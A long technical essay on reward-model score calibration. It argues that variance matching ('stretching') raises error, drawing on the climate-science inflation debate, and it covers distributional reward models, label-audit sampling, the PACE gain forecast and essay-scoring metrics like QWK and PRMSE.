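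Putting scores from different prompts on a common scale can still help when they aren't already on one. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) adjusted a judge's scores for documents found by different search queries, without changing the order of the documents within any query. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.54 to 0.80.

### How far these results apply

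HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 come from the same company and use the same helpfulness scale, but they differ in how much of the variance in ratings is between prompts. They also differ in who wrote the responses, who rated them and how, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't tell which of these differences is responsible. HelpSteer's between-prompt share of 0.26 underestimates the share for true quality, because each response had a single rater, whose noise adds to the variance within prompts. Correcting for that noise gives a share between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the reliability assumed.

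The share of variance that lies between prompts is different in other datasets. It was 81% for the reference scores in Landesberg's Chatbot Arena sample and 30% for correctness in a set of mathematics problems with 32 answers each. A reward model's prompt averages should be more useful where quality differs more between prompts, so the gain of 0.12 points and the losses of up to 0.33 are specific to HelpSteer's mix of prompts and responses.

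The training result comes from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger model might learn the prompt averages under any of the three conditions. The losses from subtracting those averages have broader support, since they appeared in reward models of several designs and on more than one kind of task. The size of the losses depended on which language models wrote the extra responses. For example, the loss for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was 0.26 instead of 0.33 with six responses from Phi-3.5-mini.

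## Whether to stretch compressed scores

Developers usually stretch a reward model's scores to get a realistic number of very high and very low ones. Stretching does this, but it makes predictions for individual responses less accurate, and there are better ways to count extreme responses.

### Four corrections

Suppose the labels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and the correlation between scores and labels is 0.6. Calibrated scores would then have an SD of 0.6. This model's scores have a mean of −0.2 and an SD of 0.4, so they are too low on average and too compressed.

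The simplest correction adds a constant that removes the mean gap:

new score = score + (label mean − score mean)

The least-squares line of labels on scores also corrects the spread:

new score = label mean + r × (label SD / score SD) × (score − score mean)

Variance matching, the usual way to stretch scores, drops r from that formula:

new score = label mean + (label SD / score SD) × (score − score mean)

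| Correction | Squared error | Calibration slope | Predicted average label, top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Constant | 0.68 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| Least-squares line | 0.64 | 1.0 | 1.60 |
| Variance matching | 0.80 | 0.6 | 2.67 |

All four rows select the same responses, whose labels average 1.60. Only the least-squares line predicts that average. Variance matching makes the error larger than it was before any correction.

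For standardized labels, the mean squared error after variance matching is 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between predictions and labels. Predicting the average label for every response gives an error of 1, so variance matching is worse than that whenever r is below 0.5. All six video reward models that Tang and colleagues compared had average correlations below 0.5, so matching their spread to that of the human ratings would give larger errors than always predicting the average rating.

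The fourth kind of correction fits a curve instead of a line, and there are two versions with different aims. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the average label of responses scored about the same. Quantile mapping replaces each score with the label at the same rank, so the top-scored 1 percent of responses get the values of the top 1 percent of labels. Here are both on the five responses used earlier to explain isotonic regression:

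| Score | Label | Isotonic regression | Quantile mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 2 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.13 with isotonic regression and to 0.40 with quantile mapping. Both gains are overstated because the curves were fitted to the same five labels used to measure the error. With many bell-shaped labels and scores, isotonic regression comes close to the least-squares line, with an error of 0.64, and quantile mapping gives the same result as variance matching, with an error of 0.80.

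These corrections never reverse the order of two responses, so they can't improve best-of-n or pooled selection. Some of them create ties, however. Isotonic regression gives three of the five responses the same value. Variance matching also creates ties if the developer limits the new scores to the rating scale. With HelpSteer2's label mean of 2.87 and standard deviation of 1.27, every score more than 0.89 standard deviations above the mean would become a 4. If the scores followed a normal curve, that would be 19% of all responses. It is safer to rank with the original scores and use the corrected ones only to predict quality.

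### Counting extreme responses

The best argument for stretching is that it corrects the count of excellent responses. If labels follow a standard normal distribution, 2.3% of them are above +2. For calibrated scores with a standard deviation of 0.6, +2 is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, and only 0.04% of scores exceed it. A developer who counted excellent responses from calibrated scores would therefore miss about 98% of them. Stretched scores give the correct share, 2.3%.

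Stretched scores can vary as much as the labels and still be extreme for the wrong responses. If labels and scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, only 24% of the responses with a stretched score more than 2 standard deviations above the mean have a label that high. As a group, the responses scoring above 2 have an average stretched score of 2.37 and an average label of 1.42.

The FineWeb-Edu counts show the same problem on real pages. Quantile mapping would change the 125 highest scores to 5, because 125 pages are labeled 5. But only 22 of the 488 pages that scored 4 or more have that label, so at least 103 of the 125 new scores would be wrong.

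A developer can get the right count from calibrated scores by also using the spread of labels around each score. In the example, labels vary around the score with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so each score implies a probability that the label is above 2.

| Calibrated score | Chance that the label is above 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 4.0% |
| 1.2 | 16% |
| 1.8 | 40% |

Adding up these chances over all responses gives the expected number of extreme ones, 2.3% of the total, even if no response scores above 2.

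Real ratings don't follow a normal curve, but the developer can use held-out ratings to measure how often items with a given score have a given label. On FineWeb-Edu, the label is 5 for 0.16% of pages scored 2, 2.8% of pages scored 3 and 4.3% of pages scored 4. If a new batch had 30,000 pages scored 2, 10,000 scored 3 and 2,000 scored 4, about 410 of them should have the label 5, assuming the new pages resemble the old ones.

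Extreme labels outnumber extreme responses, because rater noise puts some ordinary responses at the ends of the scale. With a label reliability of 0.83, the earlier estimate for HelpSteer2, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.91 if the labels have a standard deviation of 1. About 1.4% of responses are then truly above +2, compared with 2.3% of labels. Stretching scores to match the spread of the labels therefore makes them vary more than true quality does.

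### The dispute in climate science

Climate scientists have argued for decades about the same correction, which they call "inflation". Global climate models are too coarse to describe the weather in one town, so researchers fit a regression that predicts local weather from large-scale patterns such as air pressure, a method called statistical downscaling. The predictions vary less than the local weather does, and inflation scales them up until the variances match.

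The idea of stretching compressed predictions came from weather forecasting. In the 1950s, forecasters noticed that regression predicted extremes less often than they occurred, and some inflated their forecasts in response.

Von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of “Inflation” in Statistical Downscaling*, called the practice "not meaningful". Inflation assumes that large-scale patterns explain all local variation, but two days with almost the same pressure map can bring quite different rainfall. He also showed that inflation increases the error. When the standardized predictor explains the local weather with a coefficient a, the squared error of the inflated prediction is

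(1 − a)² + unexplained variance

With a = 0.6, this is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, the figure for variance matching in the table of corrections.

Von Storch recommended adding random noise instead, to represent the variation that the predictor doesn't explain. *Issues in Statistical Downscaling*, a section of the IPCC's 2001 climate assessment, lists both methods as ways to restore the lost variability.

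Adding noise to the scores of individual responses makes them worse. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 gives the calibrated scores the same spread as the labels, but it doubles the squared error to 1.28 and lowers the correlation with the labels from 0.6 to 0.36. The top 1 percent of responses by noisy score would have an average label of 0.96 instead of 1.60. Adding noise is useful for generating realistic simulated ratings, for example to test a selection procedure.

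Maraun (2013), in *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling*, found that quantile mapping is a form of inflation too. He took daily rainfall from a regional climate model for one 25-kilometer square in Germany's Harz Mountains and mapped it to the records of 20 rain gauges inside the square. The mapped rainfall had the right distribution at each gauge. But whenever the climate model simulated heavy rain, the mapping put heavy rain at all 20 gauges on the same day, even though real storms are often local. As a result, the most extreme rainfall averaged over the gauges was roughly 30% too high.

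Stretched reward-model scores have a similar fault, because averaging over a large selected group doesn't remove the exaggeration.

Inflation also exaggerates trends. At one gauge, quantile mapping made the relative decline in the heaviest winter rainfall 86% steeper. Similarly, stretching can exaggerate the difference between two language models. If the reward model detects everything that makes one model's responses better, calibrated scores give the right average difference, and stretching their spread from 0.6 to 1 multiplies it by 1.67. In the earlier example, calibrated scores understated the difference because the reward model missed most of it, so no single multiplier is right for both cases.

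The climate researcher G. Bürger then defended inflation and criticized the use of noise. Maraun, in *Reply to “Comment on ‘Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling’”*, answered that the dispute mixes up prediction and simulation. A prediction should give the expected value and the range around it, while a simulation should produce a series that looks like real weather. He argued that inflation is wrong for both, since even as a simulation it leaves out the local variation.

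To test predictions of extremes, he simulated 100,000 cases and forecast the probability that each outcome would be in the top 5%. The table gives Brier skill scores, which compare the squared error of these forecasts with that of a forecast based only on the long-run distribution. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one as accurate as the long-run forecast scores 0.

| Correlation | Regression prediction | Inflated prediction | Probability from the regression |
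|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

Inflation catches more of the extremes, but it adds so many false alarms that the forecasts are worse overall. Probability forecasts score best at every correlation. The first two columns are yes-or-no forecasts, which this score treats as probabilities of 1 or 0, so it penalizes their errors as heavily as it would if the forecaster had claimed certainty.

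Glahn (2016), in *Comment on "Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling"*, objected that many people who use forecasts want one specific value and won't accept a probability. He had co-written a 1966 note pointing out that inflation increases the error, and he claimed only that it can work for forecasting rare events, not that it is the best way.

Glahn has a point, because a missed extreme can be much worse than a false alarm. But a user in that position can lower the cut-off instead of stretching the forecasts. In the example with r = 0.6, a stretched score above 2 is the same as a calibrated score above 1.2. A response at that point has a 16% chance of a label above 2, so flagging it makes sense if missing an excellent response is at least 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Stretching builds this ratio into the scores without anyone choosing it. A developer who thinks a miss is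 twice as bad as a false alarm should flag only responses with at least a one-in-three chance of a label above 2, which means a calibrated score of about 1.66 or higher.

### Stretching in a 2026 dataset

The same correction now appears in language-model research. In *NaiAD*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 58,999 chatbot responses that contain advertisements. Each response has a score from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including its relevance and how likely a reader is to click on the advertisement. Six people rated 684 responses, and a language model scored the rest.

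The team first corrected the language model's scores by fitting them to the human ratings, with polynomial regression for two qualities and decision trees for the other two. But they write that methods that minimize squared error cause "variance compression", which squeezes extreme scores toward the middle. To restore the spread, they applied variance matching, using the mean and standard deviation of the 684 human ratings, and limited the results to the range from 1 to 5.

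Variance matching undoes part of the regression. If the regression gave calibrated scores, their standard deviation was r times that of the human ratings, where r is the correlation between the two. Variance matching therefore multiplied each score's distance from the mean by 1/r. With r = 0.6, a response whose calibrated score was one point above the mean would end up 1.67 points above it.

The team had reason to want a wide spread of scores. They designed the dataset to include responses that are good in one way and bad in another, so that models could learn to tell these qualities apart. They also drew examples from it for prompts that ask for a particular combination of scores, such as a 5 for the advertisement and a 3 for everything else. If calibrated scores never reached 5, there would be no examples for prompts that ask for a 5.

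Zhang and colleagues need responses at every level, but stretching the scores doesn't establish that people would give a 5 to a response scored 5. As evidence that the method works, they report a distance between distributions of 0.14 for relevance and 0.29 for the likelihood of a click. Shuffling the scores at random among the responses would leave that distance unchanged. Their test of the prompts with examples doesn't establish it either, because the judge that graded the new responses used the same stretched scale. A direct test would have people rate a sample of responses scored 5 without seeing the scores.

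### Models that predict a distribution

Some reward models predict a distribution of ratings for each response. Their scores need less stretching because the spread of each distribution accounts for the variance missing from the predicted averages. In the example with r = 0.6, the predicted averages have a variance of 0.36 and the distributions around them have a variance of 0.64, which add up to the label variance of 1.

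An ordinal head is one way to do this. The *WildReward* model of Peng and colleagues predicts the probability that a user's reaction, graded from 1 to 4, is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is the expected grade:

score = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

Suppose the model gives one response equal chances of a 1 or a 4, and another equal chances of a 2 or a 3. Both score 2.5, but the first has a 50% chance of a 4 and the second has none, so the probabilities contain information that the score leaves out. Adding up P(grade > 3) over many responses estimates how many would get a 4.

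That estimate is right only if the probabilities are calibrated on the pool in question. Peng and colleagues report a calibration error of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, but that error is for the probability that the higher-scored of two responses is better. They calculated this probability from the difference between the two scores, fitting the conversion on half of a benchmark and testing it on the other half. Their training data also left out reactions that gave no clear verdict, which made up about 82% of users' follow-up messages in the original conversations. A count based on the model's probabilities would therefore apply to the minority of responses that provoke a clear reaction.

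Quantile regression predicts the value below which a given share of labels should fall. For the 90th percentile, the training loss is 0.9 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per point when it is too high, so the total loss is smallest when 90% of labels are below the prediction. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained 19 predictors, for the 5th to the 95th percentile, on each of 19 qualities such as helpfulness and safety. A separate network set the weight of each quality for each prompt. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts single values.

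The gain in ranking is small, and two features of the model's design limit its use for counting extremes. The highest percentile the model predicts is the 95th, so it can't distinguish a response with a 4% chance of being excellent from one with no chance. In the example with r = 0.6, 37% of the labels above 2 belong to responses with less than a 5% chance of such a label. The model also combines qualities by averaging their percentiles, which is correct only if the qualities rise and fall together. The average of two independent qualities, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 0.71, but averaging their percentiles gives a standard deviation of 1.

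Dorka's main use for the distribution is caution. In reinforcement learning, he replaced the expected reward with the average of

−e^(−λ × reward)

over the predicted distribution, where a larger λ punishes low rewards more. With λ = 2, a response certain to get 0.5 is worth −0.37, and one equally likely to get 0 or 1 is worth −0.57, although both have the same expected reward. The language model trained this way ended with higher predicted rewards from the 5th to the 25th percentile than one trained on the expected reward, and its expected reward was about the same. The reward model that trained both language models also graded them, so the result doesn't show that people would see fewer bad responses.

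*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each response, mainly from comparisons. Comparisons alone can't determine both numbers, because doubling every mean and standard deviation would leave the predicted chance that one response beats another unchanged. The method therefore adds two yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 3, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. Under a normal curve, its mean must be 3 and its standard deviation 1. If the first chance were 98% and the second still 50%, the standard deviation would be about 0.5.

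The extra labels improved ranking in most tests. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was between 78.4% and 82.1% with them, compared with 73.2% for the same design without them and 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry rule. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, one of the new versions did slightly worse than the Bradley–Terry model, at 58.2% against 59.3%. The labels came from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek judges, so part of the gain may come from those models' ability to judge quality.

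Fang and colleagues also used the standard deviation to select responses cautiously in best-of-n. They ranked responses by a low percentile of the predicted distribution:

cautious score = mean + z × standard deviation

where z is negative for percentiles below the 50th and is −1.28 for the 10th. A response with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1 then scores 2.12, and loses to one with a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which scores 2.69. On 500 prompts, lower percentiles selected responses that a larger reward model, standing in for human judgment, rated higher on average.

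If the predicted means had been calibrated, ranking by the mean would have given the best average. The improvement therefore suggests that the model scored responses too high when it predicted a wide spread, as in the earlier example where bad responses had the most variable errors. But these predicted spreads mostly describe disagreement between raters. A response unlike anything in the training data can get too high a score and still have a narrow predicted distribution, so cautious selection doesn't guarantee protection against errors among the highest scores.

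### How many labels a correction needs

Variance matching needs very few labels, which may be part of its appeal. The labels don't have to belong to the scored responses, because the formula uses only the mean and standard deviation of the scores and of the labels. This also means it can't account for r, the correlation between scores and labels.

Fitting the least-squares line takes a small number of responses that have both scores and labels. Estimating the line from n labels adds about 2 × (1 − r²) / n to the squared error on new responses, which is 0.013 with r = 0.6 and 100 labels. The line reduces the error of the over-compressed model at the start of this section by 0.08, so the correction is worth making with as few as 20 or 30 labels.

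Predicting the quality of the top responses takes more labels. With 100 labels, the slope of 1.5 has a standard error of 0.2. The predicted average label for the top 1 percent is then 1.60, with a standard error of about 0.23. With 1,000 labels, that standard error would fall to 0.07. An isotonic curve fitted to 1,000 labels has only ten responses in its top 1 percent, and their average label has a standard error of 0.25. The line is more precise because it also uses lower-scored responses, but this is a weakness if the relation between scores and labels bends near the top.

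*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tests how well small corrections carry over to new material. Its judge gives the probability that an answer is correct, not a rating, but the correction is also a shift and a multiplier, applied to the log-odds. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted these two numbers on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, then applied them to four other kinds of task. The calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of correct answers, fell on all four. They did the same with an ordinary language-model judge built on the same base model, and the calibration error rose on all four. The multiplier was 1.04 for the first judge and 0.72 for the ordinary one.

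Even the better judge's correction failed on harder mathematics problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small language model on problems it mostly got wrong, the judge gave its answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. On programming tasks, the correction fitted to mathematics left a calibration error of 0.142. Refitting it on 100 programming answers lowered the error to 0.090, and the refitted correction did better than the old one in 19 of 20 random splits of the data. A developer who can collect a few hundred labels will usually gain more from labeling a hundred answers for each new kind of task than from labeling a larger set for the original task.

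## Checks to run before using the model for selection

A few hundred labels are enough to correct a reward model's scores, but a developer who will keep only the highest-scored responses also needs to know how good those responses are. About 1,200 labels are enough for both, if the labeled responses are well chosen.

### Drawing the sample

The responses have to come from the pool the developer will select from, with the same kinds of prompt and the same language model. The reward model must not have been trained on them. The developer scores the whole pool, which takes little compute, and has people label 1,000 randomly chosen responses, each to a different prompt.

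A random sample of 2,000 responses contains only about 20 from the top 1 percent by score. If their labels have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is 1/√20 = 0.22, so the estimate could easily be wrong by 0.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes (1/0.1)² = 100 labels from the top 1 percent, and a random sample would need 10,000 items to include that many. Drawing 100 extra responses at random from the top 1 percent and another 100 from the bottom 1 percent takes far fewer labels.

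Oversampling by score doesn't change the average label at each score, because the extra responses are drawn at random from those with similar scores. Oversampling by label does change that average, so a test set with equal numbers of pages at every label would make the FineWeb-Edu scorer look over-compressed.

Statistics for the whole pool still need weights. In the combined sample, about 110 responses represent the top 1 percent, 110 the bottom 1 percent and 980 everything between. Each response's weight is its band's share of the pool divided by the number of labels in the band, which is 0.01 / 110 at either end and 0.98 / 980 in the middle. Without weights, the extra extreme scores would inflate the correlation, from 0.67 to about 0.79 for a calibrated model with bell-shaped scores. Weighting reduces precision only slightly. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error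 of the mean gap is 0.031, compared with 0.029 for 1,200 random labels.

| Check | Labels | Standard error, invented model with r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 1,000 random | 0.03 |
| Spread ratio and correlation | The same 1,000 | 0.02 each |
| Calibration slope | The same 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Average label in the top or bottom 1 percent | 100 in each | 0.09 |
| Mean gap for one prompt type | 100 of that type | 0.09 |

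### The mean, the spread and the slope

The first check is the mean gap, because a change of raters or prompts often shows up there and would affect every later check. If the gap is more than two standard errors from zero, the developer should first rule out a change in strictness by having the new raters label some training responses. If strictness isn't the cause, adding a constant to every score closes the gap.

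The next check is whether the spread ratio, the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the labels, equals the correlation r between them. If the two agree to within sampling error, the developer should leave the spread of the predictions unchanged, even if it looks narrow compared with that of the labels.

The calibration slope, r divided by the spread ratio, expresses that comparison as one number. With about 500 labels, its standard error is 0.05, small enough to distinguish a slope of 1.1 from 1. If the slope is clearly different from 1, the developer can correct it by fitting a least-squares line to these labels, and should test the line on labels not used in the fit.

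If any of these checks fails, you can still rank responses by score, because the corrections don't change the order. A low correlation is more serious because it limits how much selection can gain.

### Reliability diagrams with bands

The same 1,000 labels are enough for a reliability diagram, but the curve needs a confidence band to show which bends could be due to chance. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* gives a band that holds for all responses at once, at a chosen confidence level such as 95%. The method assumes that the true average label never falls as the score rises. It sorts the responses by score and averages the labels over runs of neighboring responses.

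The lowest response in a run can't have a true average above that of the whole run, so the run's average label plus a margin for chance is an upper limit for that response and every response below it. Similarly, the average minus the margin is a lower limit for the run's highest response and every response above it. Each response gets the tightest limits that any run provides.

The margin has to be large because all the limits must hold at once, and a sample of 1,000 responses has 500,500 runs. If the errors are normally distributed, the margin is 5.3 standard errors instead of the usual two. The invented model's labels vary around its scores with a standard deviation of 0.94, so the margin for a run of 100 responses is 0.50. Using only runs that begin and end at the edges of ten equal groups reduces the number of runs to 55 and that margin to 0.31, but the limits then follow the curve less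 closely.

If the true average label falls at the highest scores, neither the band nor the isotonic curve can show the drop. The isotonic curve averages the falling labels with those at lower scores, so it ends in a flat stretch. If that stretch is long and lies below the diagonal, it is a reason to collect more labels in that range.

The bands can be used for two opposite tests. The first assumes the model is calibrated and looks for evidence against that, so nearly any model passes when there are few labels. The second assumes the model is not calibrated until the data show otherwise. A developer about to rely on the scores should prefer the second, although it takes more labels to pass.

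If the curve leaves the band, a straight-line correction isn't enough. The developer should fit a curve instead, or predict the average label for each part of the range.

### The top and bottom bands

The most important check is to compare the average score with the average label in the top 1 percent of scores. If they agree, the developer can select from that band and expect the predicted quality. If the average label is lower than the average score but higher than the average label just below the band, selecting from the top is still the best choice, and only the predicted quality needs correcting. If the average label is lower than in the band below, stricter selection makes the results worse, and the developer should select from below the faulty range.

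The third case also requires labels from the next band, between the 95th and 99th percentiles. A random sample of 1,000 has only about 40 responses in that band, so labeling another 60 from it would make the comparison fairer.

The bottom band matters to developers who use the lowest-scored responses as bad examples, as HelpSteer2 did, or who search for dangerous responses. If the lowest-scored responses turn out to be good, the reward model may be penalizing a style or an unusual format.

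New raters should label these bands, not the people or judge model whose ratings trained the reward model, because a reward model learns its raters' biases along with their judgment. For example, if a judge model supplied the training labels and rated long answers half a point too high, too many long answers would score near the top of the pool. The same judge would overrate them again, so only new raters would find the error.

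The developer should hide the scores from the raters and mix the top responses with ordinary ones, so that the raters don't expect every response to be excellent. In its guidelines for scoring written and spoken answers, ETS, a large US testing company, suggests giving raters a qualifying test on answers that experts have already scored, ideally covering every point on the scale. It also suggests that supervisors slip more of these answers into the raters' work to catch errors as they happen. For an audit of top-scored responses, the test should include answers that are convincing but wrong.

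The developer should audit best-of-n separately, because the top-scoring responses have to be chosen from responses to the same prompt. They can generate 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and label the highest-scored response among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The winner changes about half the time at each doubling, so this takes about four labels per prompt, or 800 in total, instead of the 12,800 needed to label every response. If the winners' average label falls after some n, that n should be the limit.

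Neither the audit nor the tail excess gives information about a larger n. If the 0.1% of responses with the highest scores are bad, they make up 6% of the winners at n = 64, which you could easily miss with 200 prompts, and 64% at n = 1,024.

### Prompt types, response lengths and later changes

Average results can hide a type of prompt on which the model does much worse. The model with the highest average in the benchmark by Malik and colleagues picked the right response out of four for 98.4% of prompts whose wrong answers were off topic, but for only 66.3% of prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter.

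The developer should compute the mean gap between predictions and labels for each type of prompt. For each type that makes up much of the top-scoring band, the developer should also compute the average label in that band. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.09 if it is based on 100 labels. Checking ten types both ways gives 20 comparisons, and at least one will probably be off by more than two standard errors by chance, so three standard errors is a better limit. A type that fails may need its own correction. If its top-scored responses are worse than its ordinary ones, it needs a different selection method.

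Length is harder to check because longer answers may really be better. It helps to compare the labels of long and short responses with similar scores. If the long ones have lower labels, the reward model overrates length, and selection will fill the top band with long answers.

An audit's results apply only to the pool it sampled. The developer should repeat the audit after changing the language model that writes the responses, the source of the prompts or the reward model, and at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. For a repeat, labeling 100 random responses and 100 from the top band is enough to detect a large change. The scores alone aren't enough, because they can stay the same while the labels fall. In the earlier example of padded answers, the average label fell from 3 to 2.2 while the average score stayed at 3.

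### Forecasting the gain with PACE

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* offers a forecast called PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion) for developers who want to know how much selection will gain before they pay to generate a large pool. In its example, a developer has 300 responses with at least two human ratings each and is deciding whether to generate 1,000 more and optimize against a reward model. Collecting a second rating for each of the 300 requires 300 extra judgments.

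PACE treats optimization as giving each response a weight proportional to e^(t × score), so a larger t moves more weight to high scores. The strength of the optimization is d, the KL divergence between these weights and equal weights. The forecast rise in the average human rating is

gain = A × √d + B × d

The coefficient A depends on how well scores and ratings agree:

A = √2 × r × SD of the ratings

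The same product, r × label SD, determines the gain from selecting a top fraction. For the invented model, A is 1.41 × 0.67 × 1.27 = 1.20, so the predicted gain from the first term is 0.38 points at d = 0.10.

The coefficient B corrects for a relation that isn't a straight line. Let Z be a score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, and J the rating's distance from its own mean. Then

B = average of (J × Z²) − ⅔ × average of (J × Z) × average of Z³

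If quality rises more slowly at high scores, the highest-scoring responses have lower ratings than a straight line predicts, and B is usually negative. With B = −0.6, the forecast for the invented model at d = 0.10 drops from 0.38 to 0.32. Stretching or shifting the scores changes neither coefficient.

The researchers estimated A and B on 30% of the items in each test and compared the forecast with the actual gain on the other 70%. They repeated this for 50 random splits. In three of the four tests, one human rater's ratings stood in for the reward model's scores, and the other raters' ratings measured quality. In the fourth, GPT-4o was the judge. The table gives the average error of each forecast at d = 0.10.

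| Forecast | News summaries | Summaries, GPT-4o judge | Translations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| A only | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| From rating and score variances only | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.623 | 0.021 |
| No gain | 0.215 | 0.068 | 0.852 | 0.333 |

The error of the "no gain" forecast equals the average gain, so PACE's error was between 4% and 17% of that gain. Adding B clearly helped on summaries and translations but helped little on stories. B is also hard to estimate, since between a quarter and half of its intervals included zero. Isotonic regression on the same ratings did about as well as PACE, so a developer who has already drawn the reliability diagram has most of the information PACE would provide.

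The main limitation of PACE is that its tests cover only gentle optimization, up to d = 0.10. Best-of-2 already has a d of about 0.19. Keeping a fraction q of a pool gives d = ln(1/q), so discarding the worst tenth gives a d of about 0.10, while keeping only the top 1 percent gives 4.6. PACE therefore can't replace labels from the top band.

Real training may also gain less than the forecast. When the researchers trained a small language model on a reward model's preferences, the gain, as scored by a separate reward model, was about half what ideal reweighting would have produced at the same d. Changing the reward model, judge prompt or rating criteria requires new estimates of A and B, although the same human ratings can be used for several reward models.

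### What essay scoring offers

Testing companies have long had to make the same decision about software that predicts the grade a human would give an essay. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) proposed guidelines that became widely used. The machine's scores should have a correlation or quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of at least 0.70 with the human scores. QWK measures agreement and penalizes large differences most. The machine's agreement with a human should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. The standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between the mean machine and human scores divided by a standard deviation, should be below 0.15. The Texas Education Agency also used QWK and SMD, along with exact agreement, in its 2024 study of automated scoring for state tests.

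These limits are conventions. The value 0.70 is usually chosen because squaring it gives about half of the variance. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) calls the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary".

QWK is the one that causes trouble for a calibrated model. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for an open-source tool for evaluating automated scoring, gives the formula for scores that aren't whole numbers:

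QWK = 2 × covariance / (label variance + score variance + (mean gap)²)

For a calibrated model, the covariance equals the score variance, which is r² times the label variance, so the formula becomes

QWK = 2r² / (1 + r²)

A calibrated model with r = 0.70 has a QWK of only 0.66, and it would need r of at least 0.73 to reach 0.70. Stretching the scores until they vary as much as the labels raises QWK to r, its highest possible value, but increases the squared error. The comparison with human agreement has the same fault when it uses QWK. If two raters have a correlation of 0.50 with each other, and a calibrated model has a correlation of 0.50 with each of them, the model's QWK is 0.40 and it fails the limit.

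The limit on the mean gap transfers well if the developer divides the gap by the standard deviation of the labels, as RSMTool does. Liu and colleagues describe a version that divides by the pooled standard deviation of the labels and the model's scores, which is smaller when the scores vary less than the labels. The invented model's gap is 0.055 with the first method and 0.065 with the second. It passes both, but the pooled version is stricter on a calibrated model for no good reason.

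Standardizing scores and labels separately can also distort comparisons between groups. RSMTool converts both to standard deviations from their means, then compares them within each group. Suppose a group's average score and average label are both half a point above the mean. In the invented model, that is 0.59 standard deviations of the scores and 0.39 of the labels, so the tool would report a difference of 0.19 even though the model's average error for the group is zero. Comparing raw scores with raw labels avoids this.

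### Correcting for noisy labels

Correlation, QWK and R² fall when the raters disagree more, even if the model is unchanged. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues showed this in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (2020) with 10,000 simulated responses whose true quality they knew. They gave the same machine scores to pairs of simulated raters with different levels of agreement. The correlation with the pair's average rating was 0.69 for the least consistent raters and 0.86 for the most consistent, and R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. Subtracting the agreement between the raters didn't remove the problem.

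Their solution is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which replaces each label with the average rating that an unlimited number of raters would give:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true quality) / (variance of true quality)

Two ratings per response are enough to estimate the variance of the rater noise, even though nobody can observe a response's true quality. The estimate is half the average squared difference between the two ratings. PRMSE is R² recomputed after subtracting this noise variance from both the mean squared error and the label variance, which is equivalent to dividing R² by the label reliability. In the simulation, PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the true value of 0.80.

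*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) splits PRMSE into a correlation, a mean gap and a spread gap. PRMSE is highest when the spread of the scores is r times that of the labels, where r is the correlation between them, and stretching the scores further lowers it. Suppose the label reliability is 0.70 and a calibrated model has r = 0.71. Its PRMSE is 0.72 and its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.67. Stretching the scores to the spread of the labels raises QWK to 0.71 but cuts PRMSE to 0.60. A developer who requires a QWK of 0.70 would therefore reject the calibrated model and accept the less accurate stretched one.

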